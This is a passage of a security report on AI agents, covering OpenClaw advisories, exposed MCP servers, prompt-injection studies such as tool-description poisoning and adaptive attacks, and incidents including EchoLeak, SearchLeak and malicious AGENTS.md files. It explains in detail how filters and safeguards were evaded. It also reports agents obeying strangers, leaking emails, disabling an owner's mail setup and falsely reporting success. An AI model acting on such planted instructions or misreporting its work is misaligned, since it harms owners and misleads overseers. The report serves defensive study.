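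The same mistake appeared in the adapters for different message channels. In 13 of the 35 February advisories, the adapter checked its list of permitted senders against a name that the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could get in by setting their display name to that of a permitted person. Telegram usernames had a similar problem, because a stranger can claim one that its owner has given up. Each service also assigns a permanent identifier, and the repairs made the adapters check that instead.

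OpenClaw's own tests had treated the Telegram behavior as correct. One test checked that the agent accepted a permitted username, and the fix reversed the expected result. Anyone who read that advisory could look for the same mistake in the other adapters, which may partly explain why channel advisories more than tripled.

Suwansathit and colleagues take the first advisories on the last three surfaces as confirmation that their map had the right scope. This is weak support, because the ten surfaces are meant to include every point where an attacker could interact with the program, so almost any new flaw would have fitted one of them. A better test would be to predict which surfaces the next hundred advisories would fall on, or to have a second team sort the same advisories without seeing the first team's answers.

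The boundaries between the surfaces are also uncertain. The flaw in how OpenClaw labelled messages between agents has a February date in the paper's references, but the February column lists no flaws for that surface. The team may have counted it under another heading at the time. Li and colleagues sort OpenClaw's flaws into six categories, including one for mistakes owners make when setting up the software. Suwansathit and colleagues have no such category, because an advisory normally describes a fault in the code.

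The numbers are more consistent with a narrow early search than with chance. If the six advisories on the three new surfaces were randomly distributed among all 470, the probability of all six falling in the later 280 would be about 4%. The much larger shift towards the gateway and the channels is even less likely to be due to chance. But programmers were adding features during those weeks, so some of the later flaws may not have existed in February.

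Parts of an agent with few advisories can still be easy to attack. Only 11 advisories concern the context window, but *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that attempts to plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw's memory and instruction files succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, depending on the file and the model. Each figure comes from 30 test cases. Attacks through skill files succeeded 23% to 77% of the time. The advisory counts are low partly because the maintainers do not usually accept this kind of attack as a flaw.

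Other products may have the same weak spots. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) calls OpenClaw highly representative because companies often imitate or copy popular open-source projects when building their own agents. Outsiders can't read the source code of these companies' agents, so they are less likely to notice which parts nobody has examined.

### A filter that reads commands as text

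OpenClaw's filter reads a command's text to work out which program it would start, then looks for that program on the owner's approved list. The operating system's shell then reads the same text and runs the command. If the filter and the shell interpret the text differently, the filter can approve a command that does damage when the shell runs it.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe three such differences, which the maintainers repaired between 22 and 24 February:

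- The shell joins a command that someone has split over two lines. The filter treated the line break as an ordinary character, so it failed to notice a second command hidden across the break.
- BusyBox is a single program that contains many others, including a shell. An owner who approved it for one job had in effect approved everything inside it.
- Many programs accept shortened names for their options. The filter blocked a dangerous option only when the command spelled the name in full.

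All three occur because the filter's interpretation of a command can differ from what the machine does with it. An attacker needs only one command that the filter interprets as an approved action but that makes the machine do something unapproved. The number of possible commands is unlimited, and each repair blocks only one family of commands that get past the filter. To block them all, the filter would have to predict the behavior of the shell and of every approved program.

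Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved commands without the shell, by passing the program's name and arguments straight to the operating system. That would deal with the split lines but not with BusyBox or the shortened options, which depend on how the approved program reads its arguments. A shorter approved list of programs that each do only one thing would probably help more, but it would make the agent less useful.

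The maintainers now describe the command-approval filter as a guardrail for what the owner intends, and they recommend a container for strong protection in *Security trust model*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. But OpenClaw passed the container's settings to Docker, the software that runs it, without checking them. Anyone who could change the settings could give the agent access to Docker's own controls and, through them, to the whole machine. The maintainers fixed this by adding 691 lines of code and removing six.

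### How smaller flaws combine

Some of OpenClaw's flaws were dangerous mainly because of what an attacker could do after exploiting them. Suwansathit and colleagues trace one attack that uses three of these flaws. The maintainers rated each one moderate or high rather than critical.

Two parts of OpenClaw accepted a gateway address without checking it. If an attacker got the model to make a tool call that named the attacker's server, OpenClaw connected to that server and sent it the owner's token. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway as the owner. The remaining flaw was in the gateway, which let anyone with the owner's access rewrite the list of approved commands. The attacker could add a program to the list, and the agent's machine would then run it.

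The paper calls this an unauthenticated path to full control because the attacker starts with no password or token. But the attacker still has to influence the model and reach the gateway over a network. The paper cites only two advisories for the three flaws, and one has the identifier of CVE-2026-25253, which the maintainers describe as a flaw in the owner's web page. The number of separate advisories is therefore unclear, although the paper prints the faulty code for each step.

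A reviewer could examine each component carefully and still miss this attack. In the tool code, sending the token to a gateway is normal, and a wrong address looks like a failed connection. In the gateway, only someone with the owner's token can change the approved list, and the owner is allowed to run commands anyway. The command filter allows the attacker's program because it is on the list. Each component behaves reasonably if the others work correctly, but none of them can check the whole route from the model's request to the command.

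Reviewing combinations takes far more work than reviewing components. Ten surfaces can form 120 groups of three, or 720 if the order matters, and each surface contains many functions. Severity ratings do not help much, because a rating usually describes one flaw by itself. An owner who installed only the critical updates would still have been vulnerable to every step of this attack.

Fixing any one step stops this attack, but attackers may still be able to use the other steps. For example, an attacker who obtained a token another way, such as through the malicious web page in CVE-2026-25253, could still use it to rewrite the approved list.

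Suwansathit and colleagues would therefore attach a record of origin to every request and use a single check to examine its whole route. SUCCESS Lab's *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (2026), a summary from the group's own laboratory, also calls for security boundaries that cover all layers together. A record of origin would work well for requests that come directly from the owner or another program. The origin of a tool call written by the model is harder to state, because any text in the model's input may have influenced the call.

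Kumar and colleagues looked for combinations on a larger scale. They ran code scanners on 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Weaknesses in how a server handles the protocol often appeared alongside weaknesses in its tools or data. They treat these pairs as evidence of multi-stage attacks, which goes too far because two weaknesses in the same program may have no path between them, and the scanners did not try to exploit either one. Sun and colleagues, who did run their attacks, confirmed a flaw in only about one in 376 repositories. They looked for fewer types of flaw, but much of the gap must be because many suspicious patterns can't be turned into a working attack.

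### MCP servers on the open internet

Source code shows how a server could behave, but not whether its owner has added a password or connected it to something sensitive. Learning that requires contacting the server. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) did this for MCP servers in July 2026.

Padilla's discovery program collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including public records of website certificates, software registries and internet scanning services. It sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and kept the ones that replied correctly. Four scans, three days apart, found 640 different servers. A testing program then tried known types of attack on 414 of them, using versions intended to do no harm and leaving out attacks that overload a server. Padilla checked the strongest results by hand.

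The tests led to 68 advisories. One server passed the text of a document search straight into a database query. Padilla confirmed the flaw from the unusually large reply, without reading the documents. Another server had a tool for fetching web pages that accepted any address, including the internal one where a cloud provider hands out credentials. The evidence was a delay of 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay shows that the server tried to connect, but not that it succeeded, because a failed connection can also take a long time.

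Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to let users run shell commands without credentials. This count is based mostly on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may be less powerful than they appear. Any that worked as described would give a stranger the same access as the server program, without the stranger having to exploit a bug.

The paper's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. A server without OAuth can still require another kind of login, so the share open to everyone may be smaller. Servers that offered tools without requiring any credential were counted only in the third scan, where they made up 106 of 464 (23%).

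Even the OAuth figure probably makes MCP servers in general look worse than they are. The discovery program set aside servers that answered with a login error, and others dropped out because they rejected every test message, so the best-protected servers were the least likely to be among the 414. Padilla goes further in the ethics statement, writing that the tests covered only servers that required no authentication.

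Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary servers that developers start and stop, and notes that a missing server has not necessarily been repaired. The scanner may also account for some of the change. Between the second and third scans, the number of candidate addresses grew by 13%, but the number of confirmed servers more than tripled. Real growth on that scale in three days seems unlikely, so the scanner had probably become better at recognising servers, and it may also have missed some that were still running.

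The largest group that internet scans miss is the many MCP servers that run on the same computer as the agent and accept no outside connections. Padilla suggests that these may be the majority, and scans can't count or test them. Attackers can still reach them indirectly, for example when an agent reads a malicious page and passes its contents to a local tool. Coverage of public servers was also low. The 640 confirmed servers are about 3% of the roughly 21,000 that a scanning company estimated in May.

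Padilla traces the missing logins to the protocol's history. MCP's designers first expected servers to run locally, where the operating system decides which programs can talk to each other. They later specified a version that works over the internet but left authentication optional. Running servers without logins was reasonable on a local machine but became risky when developers put them on the internet.

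### What the published threat lists leave out

Organisations without time to make their own map often start from a published list. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common web security risks, released one for agents in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. Its ten entries are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident or attack for six of the ten.

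Such a list can remind a team of risks it might have overlooked, such as a person approving a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently. But it gives little idea of where most flaws will turn up. More than half of OpenClaw's advisories concern the gateway and the message channels, and many of them are ordinary failures to check who is connecting. The closest entry on the list covers identities and privileges, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate with leaked credentials. Accepting connections from any website is an old kind of web flaw, which a team using only the list for agents could easily miss.

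MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional computer systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, so it is better than a top-ten list for describing an attack with several steps. Suwansathit and colleagues also build on ATT&CK, adding a stage in which the attacker manipulates what the model reads. They say ATT&CK has no equivalent to this stage, but ATLAS already includes prompt injection.

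Neither list can show that two particular components of a product create a security flaw together, since that depends on the product's code. OWASP's entry on cascading failures covers false signals that spread through automated systems, not an attacker using one flaw to reach the next. The lists also don't specify what an agent's owner meant to allow, which OpenClaw's maintainers and critics disagree about.

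### Working as designed

OpenClaw's trust model assumes that each agent serves one trusted person or a team whose members trust each other. By default, the agent runs commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval, and the maintainers call this intentional. They also close vulnerability reports that only show text steering the model, unless the attack gets past a login, a policy or a container.

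Such a policy is reasonable because a maintainer who treated every harmful command as a flaw would have to remove the product's main function. The policy also makes clear what owners must arrange themselves. Two people who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or user accounts.

In the two-week study that Steinberger disputes, Shapira and colleagues looked at what happens when an agent interacts with people outside that circle of trust. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. They set out to show that certain failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often.

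Agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One researcher invented an urgent problem and obtained a list of 124 emails from someone else's agent, followed by the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but then sent the whole email that contained it. The first agent also disabled its owner's email setup when a stranger pressed it to delete a secret, then reported success even though the secret was still in the mailbox.

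The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, even after the researcher described the request as a harmless exercise. Another refused to alter stored messages directly, although it technically could.

The paper openly describes the setup that Steinberger objects to in OpenClaw's reply. The agents had unrestricted shell access, some had administrator rights, and nothing limited their use of tools. Steinberger is right that these results do not give a failure rate for an ordinary installation.

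But the setup was closer to normal in one respect than the reply suggests, because OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts by default, according to its documentation. It was also safer than a normal setup in one way, since each agent had its own virtual machine and could not reach the files on anyone's personal computer. An agent also doesn't need administrator rights to leak emails, only the ability to read mail and answer people.

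The stronger objection is that the researchers let outsiders talk to the agents despite the warning in the trust model. By the maintainers' definition, an agent that follows an outsider's instructions has not crossed a security boundary, because its owner had already let that person in. Shapira and colleagues answer that agents need some way to identify whom they serve. OpenClaw gives the model its owner's identity, but the model can't verify that the person writing is the owner. The researchers think that better engineering can fix some of the failures, and that others come from the way current models handle instructions and data together.

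If an employee obtains a manager's private mail from an agent they share, the manager's privacy has been breached even if the software followed its policy. Whether the incident counts as a software flaw determines who is expected to act. A flaw leads to an advisory and an update that owners can install. If the policy excludes that kind of deployment, there is no advisory or update, so the owner has to notice the problem and reorganise the installation.

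How much this matters depends on how many OpenClaw agents are shared, and there are no good figures for that. Steinberger writes that most users never face the threats that arise when several people share an agent, but that the maintainers worked on them anyway because companies now run the software in production. That suggests the narrowest reading of the policy no longer fits everyone who depends on the software.

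Even if an owner follows the policy exactly and nobody else can message the agent, outsiders can still reach the model, because the agent reads text written by strangers whenever it opens an email or a web page. OpenClaw's documentation therefore advises owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage it could do.

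## Prompt injection and why fixing one case does not end it

OpenClaw's advice to assume that someone can manipulate the model applies to any agent that uses a current language model, because these models process everything in their input, from the owner's request to a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

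The model has no separate channel for text the owner trusts. Developers put markers around each part of the input and train the model to give the owner's request more weight than a sentence in an email. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns only a tendency to favor the owner's request, which varies with the wording. An email that sounds enough like the owner, or like the software itself, can have the same effect as a real request.

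### The comparison with database injection

Suppose an online shop builds each database command by pasting in whatever a customer types into the search box. A customer who types SQL, the language of database commands, can change what the command does and perhaps read the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a gap for the customer's text, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap, so the text can't change the command. A programmer who does this everywhere has removed the whole class of flaw, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

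In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that language models can't be fixed by separating commands from data, as was done for SQL injection. A database processes commands and stored values differently, so programmers can keep them apart, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training the model to favour the owner's instructions or by marking which text is data, but neither measure enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

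This is a judgement about current models, and David C writes only that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. A future model might have a separate input for instructions, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data would still leave many attacks. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The difficulty is telling whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals.

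They argue informally that an attacker can always invent circumstances that make a harmful action look appropriate, unless the agent's rules are so strict that they also block legitimate requests. This argument depends on the agent being unable to check what it reads. An agent that could look up approvals in the company's own records would not have to rely on the email, but many claims in ordinary email can't be checked this way.

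In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated attacks in which an agent mistakes an attacker's data for trusted data. The attacks could make three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on things the attacker chose, and could run code through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

### What counts as a discovery

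When a researcher reports that OpenClaw's gateway doesn't check where a connection came from, the maintainers can add the check, and the attack stops working for everyone who updates. A prompt injection report, however, describes one piece of text that worked on one model with one set of tools. An attacker can phrase the same request in endless other ways, and a filter that blocks the reported text may let the others through.

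The result can also change when the text stays the same. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the same 9,720 tests twice with the same software and models, and 635 of them (6.5%) came out differently. It is therefore more accurate to give an injection a probability of success than to say that it works or doesn't. If a text succeeds with probability $p$ each time an agent reads it, and $n$ agents read it independently, the probability of at least one success is

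$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that an attack works on any one attempt, is 1%. A maintainer who tries the reported attack ten times has a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report. An attacker who sends the same text to 300 agents has a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one.

Defenders may gain less from finding a prompt injection first than from finding an ordinary flaw first. An owner who installs the fix for an ordinary flaw in time is safe from that flaw, but blocking an injection may stop only the reported wording, and the attacker can try again by rewriting a paragraph.

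Many injections also never get a CVE. A CVE entry normally names a product and the versions that contain the flaw, but a model's susceptibility to injection can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and often no version fixes it. Vendors are more likely to accept a report if ordinary code around the model also failed, which is roughly what OpenClaw's policy requires. Without a CVE, an injection can't appear on CISA's list of exploited flaws, however often attackers have used it.

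### Poisoned tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli's tests concern the descriptions that an MCP server sends an agent for each of its tools. The agent software passes these descriptions to the model as guidance on when to use each tool. Someone who controls a server can write instructions into a description, and the model will read them before it starts on the owner's task.

The team connected each test agent to a legitimate server with file and web tools and to a malicious server. They planted a secret in a file, gave the agent a harmless task, and ran a decoy web server to record anything the agent sent out. They combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 frameworks, of which 11 were libraries for building agents and one was OpenAI's programming interface used directly. Of the 9,720 tests, 9,215 gave a result, and the team counted 2,113 of those (22.9%) as vulnerable.

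The secret reached the decoy server in only 255 of the 2,113 vulnerable cases. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In most of the other 1,371, the agent called the attacker's own tools, which the team had built to record the call and send nothing. A real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever the model gave it, so 255 probably understates the danger. But the 2,113 cases also include 290 in which the agent only read a planted file.

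None of the twelve frameworks checked the descriptions for instructions, and nine had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Rates varied far more between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Vulnerable | Tests with a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
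| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The newer Claude models resisted much better than the older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. A company that switches to a new model can therefore become safer or less safe without changing its own code. The framework still matters for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks, even though their overall rates were similar. Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from complying with it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions.

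Wording made a large difference. Attacks in the study's main category, tool poisoning, succeeded 27.2% of the time. Attacks that put the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance rule succeeded 66.0% of the time, although the change of language may not be the only reason. The team also built a simple scanner for suspicious descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they contained an instruction to use a related tool instead. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language or read like statements of policy.

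Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, and all five were unsuccessful. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the application using a server should review its tool calls. LangChain rejected two reports, saying in response to one that its library is supposed to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that its documentation treats servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, gave a similar answer but agreed to clarify its documentation.

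Each reply is reasonable, since someone who installs a malicious program can expect trouble. But a server can change its descriptions after the owner has checked them, and none of the twelve frameworks compares the new text with the old. That comparison is necessary, but each organisation expects another to make it.

### Attackers who adapt

The 45 scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that developers may have trained their newer models on similar attacks. A rate of 0.4% therefore shows good resistance to known attacks but is weaker evidence of resistance to new ones.

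In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed against each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the new attacks. In the automated attacks, a program writes some text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt.

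Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the owner's request. One marks the text in the input, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted material. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors that screen text for injections, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time. In a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

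These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector they could see its confidence score after each attempt. A criminal may lack these advantages. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually learns nothing from a failed attack, but if the agent is a popular one, they can often practise on a private copy and then send only the attack that worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

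More recent models have the same weakness. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, published in May 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Static attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time. When an automated loop adjusted the false context in each message, 96.7% succeeded.

They also found that training against injections can have side effects. In one test, the owner asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. An ordinary Llama model sent an unauthorised reply 54% of the time, while a version trained with SecAlign to resist injections did so 88% of the time. In another test, the emails contained more obvious injections. Neither version obeyed them, but the SecAlign version warned the owner about only 55% of them, compared with 90% for the ordinary model.

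### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. An outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past several safeguards.

The attacker wrote the email as if it were an ordinary request to the employee receiving it, which kept Microsoft's injection detector from recognising it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email. The text then led the model to put private information into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which would send the private information to whoever ran the site. A browser rule should have blocked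 requests to an unknown site, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the image from the attacker's site.

Aim Labs, the research group that found the attack, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and both published details on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything and $u$ was effectively zero. But $r$ was about four months, during which anyone else who found the attack could have used it.

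Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the M365 Copilot flaw. CISA's assessment of 14 June 2025, which GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces, also lists no exploitation. A victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, so the lack of customer complaints is weak evidence that no attack occurred. The best evidence would be in Microsoft's logs.

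Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that could steal data from a production AI system. The programmer Simon Willison disagrees. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), he describes it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Those attacks often needed the victim to click a link.

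Microsoft's changes reportedly included removing certain links and images from incoming mail and adding an option to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These measures closed the routes EchoLeak used, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as a request. A year later, the security company Varonis found a new way to get instructions into Copilot and data out of it. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own site with instructions in the address. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated those instructions as the employee's request and searched their mail. Copilot then put the result in an image address, which the browser loaded before the safety filter had finished. This time Bing was the permitted Microsoft service that passed on the data.

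Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in early June 2026, before Varonis published it on 15 June. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, reports no evidence of real attacks. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the personal version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. In August, Microsoft patched another Copilot prompt injection flaw that used a crafted link, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

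### Browser and coding agents in 2026

In July 2026, researchers demonstrated several new attacks on agents that browse the web or write code. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that waits for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks. It did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's mail. Constantin treats this and three other July findings as examples of the same underlying flaw. But a programmer can fix this one by adding the missing check, which an attacker could not get around by rewording a prompt.

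The Friendly Fire attack is harder to fix. It targets developers who ask a coding agent to check someone else's code for security problems. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) credits it to researchers at the AI Now Institute, who altered a copy of a Python library. The README, a text file that introduces the project, made it seem that the review included running one of the library's scripts. The agent ran the script, which started the attacker's program on the developer's machine.

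The Hacker News (2026) notes that Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for injections through configuration files. Claude Code also warns users before it trusts a folder that contains such files. Friendly Fire avoids both the patches and the warning by using a README. It worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were vulnerable in fewer than 2% of Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. The two results are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with these models resisting familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones.

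Also in July, *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) reported that Codex would follow malicious instructions in a project's AGENTS.md file when it ran unattended. Coding agents read this file for guidance on how to work in a project. Google Cloud points out that instruction files can steer an agent towards unsafe behavior without containing exploit code, so a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss them.

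Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a later field test at real companies. Researchers tracked installations of their own test code and found that agents, including Claude and Codex, had started some of them. One of the researchers, Alon Hertz, said that both agents and the people supervising them accept vendors' documentation without question. Because the test itself caused these installations, it shows that companies are exposed but doesn't show that criminals have attacked them.

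### An attack on a real machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an injection, apparently written to do harm, that the company found in October 2026 in an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but one section contained instructions for Codex to install a package that researchers already knew to be malicious. Codex began to follow them, but Forever's software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

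Nobody knows how the file got into the customer's Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file there without a click, but not that this happened to the customer. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that the package belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows computers, while the file used a command found only on Macs. It is therefore unclear how much damage the installation would have done.

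Forever reports that the attack worked on Codex in more than 90% of its tests, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. A different file that Forever wrote for Claude Code exposed a login token about half the time. The user has to start an agent in the Downloads folder for the attack to work. Forever says about half of its customers have done so, but David could not check that figure independently.

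Forever says that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because these agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md files. Waizman described a similar risk on 6 July, more than three months before Forever's report. The attacker may have read about the idea or thought of it independently, and may have planted the file before either article appeared.

One failed attempt shows that attackers have begun to try prompt injection, but not how often they succeed. An injection may leave only a paragraph in an email or a file. The agent acts through its owner's account, so the records can look like the owner's own activity. David C recommends logging the model's input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right, so a series of failed calls may be the first sign of an attack.

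### Limiting what an agent can do

Owners can be safe from an injection they don't detect. David C recommends assuming that the model will sometimes obey a stranger, and building agents with ordinary code that limits what happens next. One rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that an agent reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who sends an email has no right to search the owner's files, so an agent that has just read the email shouldn't be able to search them either.

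EchoLeak relied on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. If Copilot's answers had been unable to load anything from outside the company, the attacker's email might still have produced a strange answer, but no data would have left by that route. This kind of restriction protects against malicious wordings that nobody has found yet, whether a defender or an attacker finds them first.

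In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, only 4.6% of tests in the AG2 framework were vulnerable, and nothing reached the decoy server with any of the 18 models. The models still produced the harmful calls, but AG2 rarely completed them. The team did not measure how well the agents worked without an attack, so AG2 may have blocked useful calls too.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts what MCP servers can access. Each server gets a list of permissions, like an Android app, and a separate program blocks it from using any other files or network addresses. The model can't override this, whatever text it reads. The team generated the lists automatically from the servers' source code and sent 96 of them to developers. According to the developers who replied, 80.9% were correct without changes. The checks added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

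AgentBound can't prevent misuse of a permission that the server needs. A mail server must be able to send mail, so an injected request to send a private document to the wrong person may look the same as normal work. Stopping that requires narrower limits on the agent itself. For example, a program could give each incoming email to a new agent that sees only that email and can reply only to the sender. An attacker could still make the agent write something foolish, but it would have no private information to reveal.

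That agent also couldn't check the owner's calendar before agreeing to a meeting, or look up an earlier conversation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same objection to strict isolation, because an agent that can't act on anything in an outside email will ignore a genuine approval along with a false one. The owner can recover some usefulness by personally approving each sensitive action, but then has to read the requests carefully, and the agent can't finish the job unattended. David C accepts that some risk will remain even in a well-designed system, and suggests that language models may not be suitable for tasks where that risk is unacceptable.

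## How many flaws remain and who finds them first

Strict limits on an agent matter most if its software still contains unreported flaws. Nobody can count those flaws directly, so researchers estimate their number from the dates of past reports or from how often different people report the same flaw.

### Estimates from the dates of reports

A researcher can fit a curve to the running total of reported flaws and see where it levels off. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), compare several such curves, including one of their own. They observe that a new operating system gets more attention as people adopt it, and less once a newer competitor appears. Their equation is

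$$\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = A\,\Omega\,(B-\Omega),$$

where $\Omega$ is the number of flaws found so far, $B$ is the number that people will eventually find, and $A$ is a constant that sets the pace. The $\Omega$ on the right stands in for growing attention, and $B-\Omega$ is the number of flaws left to find. The rate peaks at $AB^2/4$, when people have found half of the flaws, so the running total forms an S. If the best-fitting curve has $B = 100$ and people have reported 60 flaws, the estimate is that they will find another 40.

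The curve fitted Windows 95 well, because reports of its flaws had levelled off at 50. But few people still used Windows 95 by then, so an estimate of its remaining flaws had little practical value. Windows XP was near the peak of its popularity, and its 88 known flaws lay close to a straight line. Several other models fitted that line well, although they make different predictions about what happens later.

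$B$ is even harder to estimate from early data. While $\Omega$ is small, the rate is roughly $AB\Omega$, so we can estimate the product $AB$ but not $A$ or $B$ separately. Suppose one program has $A = 0.001$ and $B = 100$, and another has $A = 0.0001$ and $B = 1{,}000$, with time in months. When people have found ten flaws in each, the expected rates are 0.90 and 0.99 flaws a month. A few months of reports wouldn't be enough to tell these rates apart, but people will eventually find 90 more flaws in the first program and 990 more in the second.

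A curve can also level off while many flaws remain. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013), which tests such curves on browsers, notes that people may lose interest in a program once it is outdated. $B$ doesn't include the flaws they would have found had they kept looking.

### Estimates from duplicate reports

Duplicates offer another way to estimate what remains. If most new reports describe flaws that someone has already reported, searchers have probably found most of what they are able to find. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise. The probability that the next valid report describes a new flaw is about

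$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of flaws with exactly one report and $N$ is the number of valid reports, including duplicates.

Suppose a project has received 20 valid reports. Eight flaws have one report each, three have two and two have three, which makes 13 different flaws. The next valid report then has about an 8 in 20, or 40%, chance of describing a new one, because a report picked at random from the 20 has that chance of describing a flaw that none of the other 19 describes.

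A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unreported flaws. It is $n_1^2/(2n_2)$, where $n_2$ is the number of flaws with exactly two reports. In the example, the formula gives $64/6$, or about 11, so the project may have found only about half of its flaws.

To use either formula, a project has to count duplicate reports, which OpenClaw's published totals don't list separately. The speed of publication also affects the result, because people stop reporting a flaw once it is public. A project that published every flaw within a day would receive few duplicates, so the number of flaws left to find would look almost endless. But if ten people run the same AI tool on the same code, they may all send in the same report, which makes it look as if few flaws remain.

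The 40% figure also applies only to another report from similar searchers. An attacker who uses different methods, or examines a component that those searchers ignore, may be much more likely to find something new.

### Assumptions that agent software breaks

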